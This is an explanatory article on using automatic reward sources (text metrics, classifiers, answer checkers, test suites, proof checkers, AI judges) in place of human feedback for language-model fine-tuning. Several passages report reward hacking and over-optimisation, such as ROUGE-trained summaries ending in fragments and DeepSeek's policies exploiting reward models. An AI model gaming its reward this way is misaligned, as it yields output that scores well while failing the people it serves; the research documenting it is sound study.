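# Oracle rewards in place of human feedback in language model fine-tuning

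## What a reward oracle is and what it replaces

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. After this pretraining, the model continues whatever text it is given, which often answers a question poorly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with senators, calendar trivia and a treaty on plant breeders' rights.

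Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that changes how the model responds. Researchers who fine-tune with rewards call the model a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, and they try to make better responses more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which responses are better by choosing between them. A reward oracle is any source that a training procedure can query for a response's score and whose scores it treats as correct. The oracles that save labour are automatic, such as a program that runs code against its tests.

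### Fine-tuning on human choices

InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, set the pattern for fine-tuning with human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the policy to imitate. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine sampled responses, which gave between six and 36 pairs per prompt. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a copy of GPT-3 altered to output a single number, to give the preferred response the higher score. The policy then wrote responses to 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each response, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raised the probability of high-scoring responses in small steps.

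The contractors preferred the outputs of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

People compare responses in this pipeline because they are bad at scoring them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), from an earlier OpenAI project, found that raters could not make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number. Comparisons are noisy too. Ouyang's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ziegler and colleagues themselves picked the best of four texts, they agreed about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

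### From choices to rewards

To turn choices into scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It makes the chance that a person prefers response A to response B a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73% probability that a rater picks A. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each choice adds −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) to the loss. With the rewards above, a choice of A adds 0.31 and a choice of B adds 1.31, so less probable choices have a larger effect on the network's adjustment.

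Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that pairwise choices identify only differences in reward. Rewards of 102 and 101 would fit the same data as well as rewards of 2 and 1. A score from a reward model trained on these choices is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

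The formula also assumes that preferences are transitive, so if people mostly prefer A to B and B to C, they must mostly prefer A to C. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), real preferences violate this assumption, as well as the assumption that only reward differences matter. If a group of raters mostly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can reproduce that cycle, but a reward model trained on those choices will still assign a score to each.

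### Training the policy without letting it drift

With a reward in hand, the obvious objective is the highest average reward. Pursued alone it goes wrong, because a learned reward is accurate only for text resembling what the raters saw. Trainers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original policy:

J(π) = average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y a response that the policy π writes, and π_ref the policy before this stage of training. The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). The coefficient β sets how heavily drift from π_ref is penalized, so a response that is ten times as probable under π as under π_ref incurs a penalty of 2.3β. Ziegler and colleagues gave two main reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and it keeps the text coherent when the reward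 concerns only style.

This objective has an exact solution. Under the best policy, each response's probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(r(x, y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If the only two possible responses start out equally probable and have rewards 2 and 1, the better one ends at 73% with β = 1, 88% with β = 0.5, and above 99.99% with β = 0.1. PPO only approximates this solution because there are too many possible responses to list.

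Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same solution to rewrite the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, then trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. This removes the separate reward model but still requires human choices. A reward oracle instead removes the need to collect those choices.

### Reward oracles and preference oracles

*Q-Probe* (Li, Jelassi and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for picking the best of several sampled programs, describes an oracle setting with a set of training prompts and access to the true reward r(x, a) for each of those prompts x and any response a. In programming, test cases provide this reward, which is 1 if a program passes all of them and 0 otherwise. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected reward, without first having to estimate the reward from human choices.

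The theoretical literature allows a reward oracle to be noisy. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) define a reward oracle that returns a number between zero and some maximum, correct on average, and they use it to represent either a verifier or a human labeller. They count the queries because even an automatic verifier, such as a formal proof checker, may need a great deal of computing time.

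A preference oracle returns less information than a reward oracle. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition in which the learner submits a prompt and two responses and receives a single bit, 1 if the first response is preferred and 0 if the second is. The bit is random, with a probability that depends on the prompt and the two responses. Anyone with a reward oracle can build a preference oracle by comparing two scores. Estimating reward differences from a preference oracle requires repeated queries and the Bradley–Terry assumption. If response A beats response B in 73% of many comparisons, the log-odds give a reward difference of about 1, but the level of either reward stays unknown. If preferences run in a cycle, no reward function fits them.

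"Oracle" can also refer to something unavailable in practice. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, use "oracular reward" for the function that supposedly governs a person's choices, which they note is not accessible in practice. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, reserve "oracle verifier" for an unattainable judge that is never wrong. Li and colleagues mean a function that the trainer can call, and the word has that meaning from here on. In the definition, "treated as correct" describes how training uses the score and leaves open whether the score is correct.

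Once a callable reward exists, the pipeline needs only a small change. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. A correct answer earns a fixed reward and a wrong one earns zero. By the exact solution above, if the original policy solves a problem 10% of the time and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the best policy solves it 45% of the time with β = 0.5 and almost always with β = 0.1. Lambert now describes RLVR as one of three parts of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and preference tuning, which includes RLHF.

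### Asking about any response, or only stored ones

The trainer's access to the oracle matters as much as the score. Li and colleagues call access online if the trainer can submit any response to a training prompt and get its reward, and offline if the trainer has only a file of responses and their scores. They exclude a still stronger kind of access, queries about the test prompts, because a method could then search for high-scoring answers during the test.

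The distinction matters because training changes what the policy writes, so a file of scored responses covers only what the old policy wrote. Ziegler and colleagues measured the effect with human labels on two tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, raters preferred the policy trained with fresh labels 71% of the time over one trained only with labels on the original model's outputs. The two did equally well at continuing a story in a given style.

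Collecting human judgements during training is awkward. Ziegler and colleagues had to pause training whenever the labels fell behind schedule, and they retrained the reward model 19 times. Each run used two million scored responses, while the summarisation models used 60,000 human labels. No team of raters could have scored all of those responses, so the reward model scored them instead. A network fitted to a limited set of human choices can score any text, though its scores for unfamiliar text are extrapolations. A program that runs tests can score new responses directly as training produces them.

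### Kinds of reward oracle

The oldest kind of reward oracle is a text metric. BLEU, for translation, and ROUGE, for summaries, measure the overlap between the words of a response and those of a human-written reference text. Researchers used both as rewards before they applied RLHF to language models. A classifier can also provide rewards, and it doesn't need a reference text. For example, a network trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones can reward a policy for writing positive text.

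A verifier checks a response against a fact, a test or a rule, and usually returns 1 or 0. It may compare a final answer with an answer key, run unit tests on a program, or pass a proof to a proof checker. Most verifiers follow fixed rules, but *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also counts models that judge whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent.

An external reward model is the same kind of network that RLHF trains, but someone else has already trained it on human labels. Using it avoids collecting new labels but also means accepting the earlier raters' preferences.

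An AI judge is a language model prompted to score one response or compare two, often using a rubric (a written list of criteria). A judge that only compares responses is strictly a preference oracle, but trainers can easily convert its comparisons into rewards.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that reward models apply broadly but need preference data and can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can check. Many systems now combine the two. VerIF, for instance, uses code to check the parts of an instruction that code can test and a language model to check the rest.

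### Training a model, or imitating raters

Papers use oracles for two purposes that are easy to confuse. The first is to train a model that somebody means to use, with the oracle's scores permanently replacing human judgement. The second is to simulate human raters in an experiment, where nobody intends to use the resulting policy. For example, a researcher testing whether a new method needs fewer labels can use a known reward function to generate the labels that people would otherwise provide.

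Ziegler and colleagues used one classifier both as a direct reward and as a simulated human rater. They trained it on Amazon reviews to recognise positive sentiment, and the policy's task was to continue excerpts from books. In one set of runs, the policy trained directly on the classifier's score. In another, the classifier picked the continuation it scored highest, and the policy trained on a reward model learned from those picks. With 20,000 to 60,000 queries to the simulated rater, the policy did almost as well as it did with direct access to the score. Because the true reward was a known function, the researchers could also calculate the best possible policy and measure how close each run came to it, which is not possible with real raters.

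A policy later trained on 5,000 human choices beat the policy trained on the classifier in 77% of comparisons. The classifier was good enough to test the method, but it was a poor substitute for human labels when the aim was text that people like.

An oracle used to train a model for deployment must judge quality correctly, since the model learns its mistakes. An oracle that simulates a human rater can have arbitrary preferences, provided that it is about as hard to learn from as people are. The mock rater was easier to learn from because it never contradicted itself, while the researchers agreed on only about 60% of their own four-way choices. Such an experiment may well underestimate the number of queries needed with real raters.

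### What an oracle needs in order to replace human labels

For training a model that people will use, an oracle has to meet three conditions.

A reward oracle must be able to score new responses. Training produces millions of samples that nobody has seen before, so a file of past ratings is not enough. Any other input the oracle needs must also be available. For example, an answer checker needs an answer key for each problem, and ROUGE needs a reference summary for each article.

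The score must also agree with what is wanted, which can depend on whose preferences are used. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of their contractors and researchers, and they make no claim about human values at large. Chaudhari and colleagues add that a reward model averages over its raters and can produce scores that match no single rater's preferences. This matters a good deal for questions of taste, but hardly at all for tasks with a right answer. No ready-made oracle scores outputs according to one particular person's taste.

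Finally, the agreement must hold after training. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define this condition precisely in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a score a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, the policy before training. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In one of their traffic simulations, a few automated cars influence the flow of human drivers. Under normal driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed looks like a sensible reward. When they trained the cars to maximise speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became worse than before.

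A correlation is an average over the base policy's responses, whereas training favours the responses that score highest, however rare they were before. Suppose about half of a policy's responses are good and score 1, about half are ordinary and score 0, and one in 10,000 is worthless but the oracle mistakenly gives it 3. A check on a few hundred samples would probably find no errors. Under the KL-regularised objective, worthless responses make up about 0.1% of the total with β = 1 and 81% with β = 0.2.

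The KL penalty protects against a faulty oracle. If the penalty is too weak, a policy's score can keep rising while its quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that penalising departure from the base policy can guarantee a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, with a heavier penalty where the oracle's reward correlates less with the true reward. They argue from their theory for measuring departure by the chi-squared divergence between the situations that the two policies bring about, and in their experiments this often did better than KL.

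An AI judge can agree well with stronger models before training and still produce a poor policy when it supplies the reward. Plesner and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models to answer medical questions, using various AI judges for the reward and no effective KL penalty. They measured each judge's agreement with three frontier models on a fixed set of responses, using F1, where 1 is a perfect match. Two judges, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B, scored about 0.76 on the hard questions. The 8-billion-parameter policy trained with Gemma was among the best in the study. The one trained with Qwen3 8B, in effect a model grading its own answers, ended up worse than the model it started from. The study does not explain why, and the frontier models' judgments are only a proxy for the truth. Its results suggest testing an oracle on responses from the policy it has trained, because a test on the original policy's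 responses can miss this failure.

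## Text metrics and classifiers as rewards

Before RLHF, researchers used reinforcement learning to train translation and summarisation systems on the automatic metrics they already used to evaluate them. BLEU, the standard metric for translation, measures what share of a translation's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in a human reference translation. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the translation is too short. ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, instead measures how much of the reference summary's wording appears in the summary being scored. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts word pairs, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

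The systems of the mid-2010s learned by raising the probability of each next word in a reference text. In training they always continued from correct words, but in use they continued from their own, so their errors accumulated. They also never learned that one imperfect translation is better than another. A metric can rank imperfect outputs, but ordinary training needs a score that changes smoothly with the network's weights, and a count of matching words changes in jumps. Reinforcement learning needs only the score. The system samples an output, compares its score with a baseline, and makes the output more probable if it scored higher and less probable if it scored lower.

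### Google's translation system

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu and colleagues (2016) rewarded each translated sentence with a metric similar to BLEU, which they called GLEU, because BLEU suits a whole test set better than a single sentence. GLEU counts the sequences of one to four tokens that the output and the reference share, then divides that count separately by the number of such sequences in the output (precision) and in the reference (recall). The reward is the smaller of the two. If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the system writes only "the cat sat", all six of its sequences match, but the reference has 18, so the reward is 0.33.

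The team first trained the system on reference translations until it stopped improving. In the reward stage, they sampled 15 translations of each sentence to estimate the average reward and used that estimate as the baseline. They also kept a small term for the likelihood of the reference translation to stabilise training.

On English to French, the reward stage raised the average BLEU of single models from 38.95 to 39.92. On English to German, BLEU fell slightly, from 24.67 to 24.60. Reward training had taught the models to translate sentences without leaving parts out. Adjusting how the system searched for a translation was an easier way to get some of the same effect, and with it part of the French gain. On the development set, reward training raised BLEU by about 1.7 points with the plain search and 0.8 with the adjusted one.

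For the human test, Wu and colleagues combined eight models, and raters fluent in both languages scored 500 examples from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The reward stage raised the combined system's BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, but its average rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. They suggested that the reason might be the small sample, the small BLEU gain, or a mismatch between BLEU and quality as people perceive it.

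An older phrase-based system in the same test had a BLEU of 37.0 and a rating of 3.87, so the move to the neural system raised the rating by about 0.18 points per BLEU point. At that rough rate, another 0.81 BLEU should have added about 0.14 to the rating. A sample of 500 may be too small to show such a difference. But the result would also be expected if gaining BLEU points by optimising BLEU improves ratings less than gaining them by building a better translator. Because of this doubt, the team left the reward stage out of its experiments on Google's production data.

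### Summaries trained on ROUGE

The damage was clear in summarisation. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus et al., 2017) trained a model on CNN and Daily Mail articles, first on reference summaries and then with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the model wrote one summary by sampling and another by taking the most probable word at every step. Training made the sampled summary more probable if its ROUGE-L was higher than the other's, and less probable if it was lower. A third version combined this reward with training on reference summaries. Five people then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10.

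| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Then ROUGE-L reward alone | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Then reward and reference summaries together | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE scores wrote the summaries that people found hardest to read. Their most common fault was a string of broken sentences at the end. One summary of a report on the Bahrain Grand Prix ended with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the more readable summary from the model trained only on references scored 41.58. ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, so a stray "In" can add a match even if it isn't part of a sentence. With ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

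The combined objective restored readability and kept about half of the gain in ROUGE-1. Its likelihood term worked much like the KL penalty in RLHF, but it kept the model close to human-written summaries rather than to its own earlier behaviour. The likelihood term in Google's system may also explain why raters there saw neither improvement nor harm.

*Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) excludes the ROUGE-only model from its comparison because of the model's poor readability. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) keeps ROUGE-L as a reward but adds one for salient content and another for entailment (whether one text follows logically from another). In a human evaluation of 100 samples, its summaries beat those of an earlier model without these rewards on both relevance and readability.

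A metric could also be used to simulate human feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) trained a translation system on automatic scores, which they made skewed, noisy and coarse like human ratings.

### A sentiment classifier as the known reward

BLEU and ROUGE need a reference text for every input, which makes little sense when the task is to continue a story. In their sentiment experiments, Ziegler and colleagues used their review classifier's log odds as the reward, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the classifier gives to "positive". A p of 0.73 gives a reward of 1, and a p of 0.99 gives 4.6. The log odds keep rising as p approaches 1, so the policy can always increase its reward by making its text more emphatic, and only the KL penalty keeps the text coherent.

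The policy was given 32 to 64 tokens of a book and generated 24 more. Training on 20,000 to 60,000 of the classifier's choices of continuation worked almost as well as training directly on its scores. It used only 1% to 3% as many queries, because direct training scored two million continuations. The reward model fitted to those choices sometimes sped up training early in a run.

Direct access to the true reward did not by itself produce the best policy. The researchers estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the original policy and weighting each by exp(r/β), as in the exact solution to the KL-regularised objective. After training on two million continuations, PPO's reward was still well below the optimum's at the same KL divergence, but longer training closed most of the gap.

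A policy trained on 5,000 human choices did about as well as one trained on 20,000, which won 52% of comparisons between the two. The synthetic comparisons had to bring the policy close to the maximum of a precise score, while the human choices had to produce text that raters would call "positive and happy". Because these goals differ, the counts don't show that people are easier to learn from than a classifier.

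The human-trained policy's 77% win rate against the classifier-trained one probably somewhat overstates the advantage of human labels, because the judges came from the same labelling company as the people who supplied the training labels. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation perilous. The classifier was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on product reviews, and the language of positive reviews is a poor guide to whether a scene in a novel is happy.

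A toxicity classifier can also supply a reward, with the sign of its score reversed so that the policy gets a higher reward for text the classifier rates as less toxic. The policy can again score well by writing bland text or by being offensive in ways the classifier doesn't recognise. The toxicity score falls in either case, so human readers have to check the text.

### Why the DPO paper used a classifier

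When the reward comes from human choices, nobody knows its true value. If one training method produces worse text than another, the cause may be a bad reward model or a bad optimiser, and the experimenter cannot directly tell which. Defining the true reward as a classifier's score removes this uncertainty.

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) had already turned the sentiment task into a benchmark in which a model completes a partial IMDb film review positively and a classifier scores it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023), which introduced DPO, used a version of this task to test how well each method handles the central trade-off in the RLHF objective, between reward and closeness to the original model. A policy can nearly always get more reward by drifting further from the original, so a higher reward alone does not make a method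 better. A fair comparison uses the highest reward each method reaches at each level of KL divergence, which the researchers call the reward–KL frontier. They could measure it because they could compute the true reward of any text the policy wrote. For summaries and dialogue, they had no true reward, so they used GPT-4 to judge which response was better.

The starting policy was GPT-2-large, fine-tuned on film reviews. It generated four completions for each of 25,000 openings of two to eight tokens. Each set of four completions made six pairs, for a total of 150,000. In each pair, the completion that the classifier scored as more positive counted as preferred. The team switched to a larger classifier after finding the default one's scores somewhat inaccurate. They then made 22 training runs with various methods and penalty strengths, and measured reward and KL divergence every 100 steps.

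DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence. It even beat PPO-GT, a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's own scores instead of a reward model fitted to the pairs. It beat both an off-the-shelf implementation of PPO-GT and one the researchers tuned themselves.

DPO beat PPO-GT despite having only comparisons, while PPO-GT had the true reward, so the PPO runs must have stopped short of their optimum. Weighting the original policy by exp(r/β) gives the highest true reward that any policy can have at the same KL divergence, so no method can beat PPO-GT if PPO-GT reaches its own optimum. The shortfall fits the gap that Ziegler and colleagues had measured. A likely cause, according to Rafailov and colleagues, is that PPO's updates can be very noisy unless the trainer subtracts a well-estimated baseline from the reward, while DPO needs no baseline. The experiment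 is good evidence about optimisers on a small, easy task, but it gives no reason to prefer comparisons to scores when scores are available.

*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) repeated the IMDb comparison with variants of DPO that measure drift in other ways, and they again did better than PPO with the true reward. Others doubted that the result would carry over. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) constructs a case with three possible responses, one of which the original policy never writes. DPO can minimise its loss on the preference data and still give that response a probability of 90%, which PPO avoids because its KL penalty applies to everything the policy writes. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) objects that earlier comparisons relied on narrow domains with known rewards or on small synthetic settings, and instead compares the two methods across a wide range of preference datasets.

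### Use in 2025 and 2026

Overlap metrics are still used in translation, as one reward among several. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes open translation models that Google trained on five rewards at once. One is ChrF, which measures overlap with a reference translation, in this case a synthetic one. The other four need no reference: a learned metric that predicts human quality scores, a model trained on human error annotations, an AI judge that marks phrases a native speaker would not use, and a general-purpose reward model.

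Professional translators then compared the largest model with the Gemma 3 model it was built from, in ten language pairs. The fine-tuned model made fewer or less serious errors in seven pairs and did about as well as the original in the two pairs with German as the target. It did worse from Japanese to English because it mistranslated more names. The comparison measures the combined effect of supervised training and all five rewards, so it cannot isolate ChrF's contribution.

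*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) revives BLEU as a reward for following general instructions and relies on strong reference answers.

Sentiment classifiers remain common in research, mostly because, like gold reward models, they provide a known truth for testing methods. *PITA* (2025) uses one to distinguish methods given the true reward from methods given only preferences. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) uses one to simulate a minority group whose members give positive sentiment a weight of 70% and brevity 30%, alongside a majority that cares only about brevity. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) and *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) use the same classifier as the DPO paper.

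Recent work also still compares methods by reward and KL divergence. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) reports sentiment rewards of 0.941 and 0.945 for two versions of a method for steering a model's internal activity, with KL divergences of 0.028 and 0.033 per token. The second version has a slightly higher reward but also a higher KL divergence, so these figures do not show which is better.

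## Answer checkers, software tests and proof checkers as rewards

Text metrics and classifiers score features that tend to accompany quality, such as shared wording or a positive tone. When a task has a right answer, a verifier can check whether the response is correct, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is based on such checks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes RLVR as a principal method for improving the reasoning of language models but stresses that verifiers are themselves programs with faults.

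### One training step

Suppose the question is "What is 17 × 24?" and the answer key holds 408. The policy generates several responses, say eight, sampled separately so that they differ. The verifier finds the final answer in each response, compares it with the key and returns 1 or 0. The trainer converts these rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each response did than expected. It then adjusts the network to make responses with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable.

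PPO, the usual algorithm in RLHF, trains a second network to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which many RLVR systems use, does without that network and compares each response with its own group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one response is correct, its advantage is about +2.65, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. If all eight are correct, or none are, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. A policy that solves a problem 1% of the time fails all eight attempts in 92% of groups, so RLVR needs problems that the policy can already solve sometimes.

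In the simplest version, every token in a response gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped reach the answer. A limit called clipping keeps each update small. With the common setting of 0.2, training stops pushing a token's probability up once it is 20% higher than when the policy generated the response, and down once it is 20% lower. Many systems also keep the KL penalty from RLHF.

### Choosing among programs with a test-trained probe

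An oracle can improve results even if the language model never changes. For Q-Probe, Li and colleagues sampled programs from Code-Llama-7B for 464 problems in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with tests, and ran the tests to get each program's reward. They trained only a probe, a list of 4,096 weights that turns the model's internal representation of a problem and a program into one number. For a new problem, the model generates 48 programs, and the method picks one at random, strongly favouring those the probe scores highest. As the number of samples grows, this procedure approaches the exact solution to the KL-regularised objective, with the probe's score as the reward.

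Q-Probe had no access to the tests for the 500 evaluation problems. A single program sampled from the original model passed 29% of the time, and the probe's choice passed 46% of the time. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful programs reached 42%. Showing the model five solved examples and then using the probe reached 52%. For 76% of the problems, at least one of the model's 48 programs was correct, so on many problems the probe passed over a correct program.

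The probe's training objective made a large difference. A probe trained to predict each program's reward reached only 38%, the same as the original model when it always wrote its most probable program. The 46% came from a probe trained to compare programs for the same problem. According to Li and colleagues, the reward-predicting probe used much of its capacity to learn which problems were hard, which doesn't help in choosing between two programs for one problem. GRPO also avoids this waste by comparing outputs within a group.

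With only 50 training problems, the method reached about 40%. It also raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 25% to 45%. With OpenAI's stronger GPT-3.5 as the base model, the MBPP pass rate rose only from 65% to 69%. Li and colleagues suggest the gain was smaller because this model had less room to improve and the probe had to rely on another model's internal representations.

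### Tülu 3 and the name RLVR

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, used verifiers in the last stage of training a general assistant. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models on example answers, then on preference pairs with DPO, and finally with PPO on verifiable rewards. The last stage used 29,946 prompts. About a quarter came from GSM8K and another quarter from MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The rest were instructions with constraints that code can check, with a separate checking function for each type of constraint. A correct response received a reward of 10 and an incorrect one received 0.

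The results below compare the models before and after this last stage, in per cent. IFEval measures how well a model follows checkable instructions.

| Benchmark | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Safety (six tests) | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Average of all benchmarks | 64.4 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

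The gains were modest and mostly limited to the skills that the verifiers checked. Scores on safety, which no verifier checked, fell slightly. The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, improved more on MATH, from 59.9% to 67.3%, but 3.5 of those 7.4 points only made up for a drop during the DPO stage.

Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's score to the verifier's. The combined reward did worse on GSM8K than the verifier alone and made the average results noisier. Even with a verifier as the reward, weakening the KL penalty usually let the policy drift further and lowered its average score across all benchmarks, since a reward for correct arithmetic does nothing to preserve the model's other abilities.

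### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed a much larger effect. The team trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by reinforcement learning alone, without examples of reasoning to imitate. At each training step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions in mathematics, programming and logic. Rules compared the mathematical answers with a key, and a compiler ran the programs against test cases. A second reward of equal weight went to responses that put their reasoning and answer inside the required tags.

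Over 10,400 training steps, the policy wrote about 5.3 million responses. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. The responses grew much longer, and the policy began to check its own work and try alternative approaches, although the reward depended only on the final answer and the format.

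The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response, since neither fault affected its reward. DeepSeek then built the full R1 model in several stages, starting with thousands of examples of readable reasoning. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This slightly lowered task performance, but it accepted the loss because people prefer readable text.

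The team avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training, and because retraining a reward model takes a lot of computing power. They kept reward models for general requests, where no rule can check whether advice is helpful or an essay is well written. DeepSeek-V3 labelled preferences for the helpfulness model by comparing each pair of responses four times, in random order, which left 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. A separate safety model learned from responses labelled safe or unsafe. The team used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking.

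### Checking without an answer key

An answer key limits training to problems that somebody has already solved, but many problems are much easier to check than to solve. For example, a program can tell whether a completed Sudoku grid obeys the rules without having the solution. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) used this difference to produce training problems automatically. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write programs that each generate one kind of puzzle and check the answers. An AI judge removed faulty programs, and the team also dropped programs whose harder settings did not lower the success rate, which left 418 kinds of puzzle.

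Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 16,000 of these puzzles raised its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, from 65.9% to 75.2%. Its GSM8K score rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, although the puzzles included no mathematics written to improve it. He and colleagues also found that code-based verifiers improved the BIG-Bench Hard score by 14% relative to the original model, while training towards answers written by a language model improved it by 4%. Code can check answers that the model writing the puzzle could not have worked out itself.

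Verifiers can also score work done on a computer. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a Tencent agent that operates ordinary desktop software to do tasks such as moving information between applications. A program inspects the final state of the machine, including its files and databases, and returns 1 or 0. Tencent trained the model first on examples of successful work and then with these rewards. The finished model completed 41.0% of 100 long office tasks, 17.7 percentage points more than the Qwen3.6-27B model it started from. The gain covers both training stages, so it does not show how much the verifiers added.

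GRPO's baseline needs to change for long tasks. Failed attempts often take more turns than successful ones, so a plain group average gives failures too much weight. Suppose one attempt succeeds in 10 turns and earns a reward of 1, while another fails in 30 and earns 0. With the ordinary baseline of 0.5, the successful attempt's turns receive a total advantage of +5 and the failed attempt's turns −15. Tencent's team weights the baseline by turns, which lowers it to 0.25. Each successful turn then gets +0.75 and each failed turn −0.25, for totals of +7.5 and −7.5. The team also discards groups in which every attempt has the same outcome.

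### Proof checkers

A proof checker seems to be the best available verifier. In Lean, a language for formal mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) lists formal proofs, mathematics and code among the areas where researchers have applied RLVR extensively. However, each problem first needs a formal statement, and the kernel cannot check whether that statement matches the intended problem. For example, if the statement's assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, so a proof of the conclusion is worthless.

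Such mismatches are common. Gupta and Joshi audited five collections of formal problems and reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them proved mechanically. Some statements were vacuous, which inflates a model's score, and others were impossible to prove, which lowers it.

A proof checker can still be a useful reward when the translation into formal language is imperfect. One experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review used the policy's most common answer to each problem as a provisional key, in place of a real answer key. It then translated that answer into Lean and required a proof. About 15% of the answers that passed were wrong, presumably because of translation errors, since the kernel checks proofs strictly. The trained models still did about as well as models trained with real answer keys. One pair averaged 35.40 and 35.56 across nine benchmarks.

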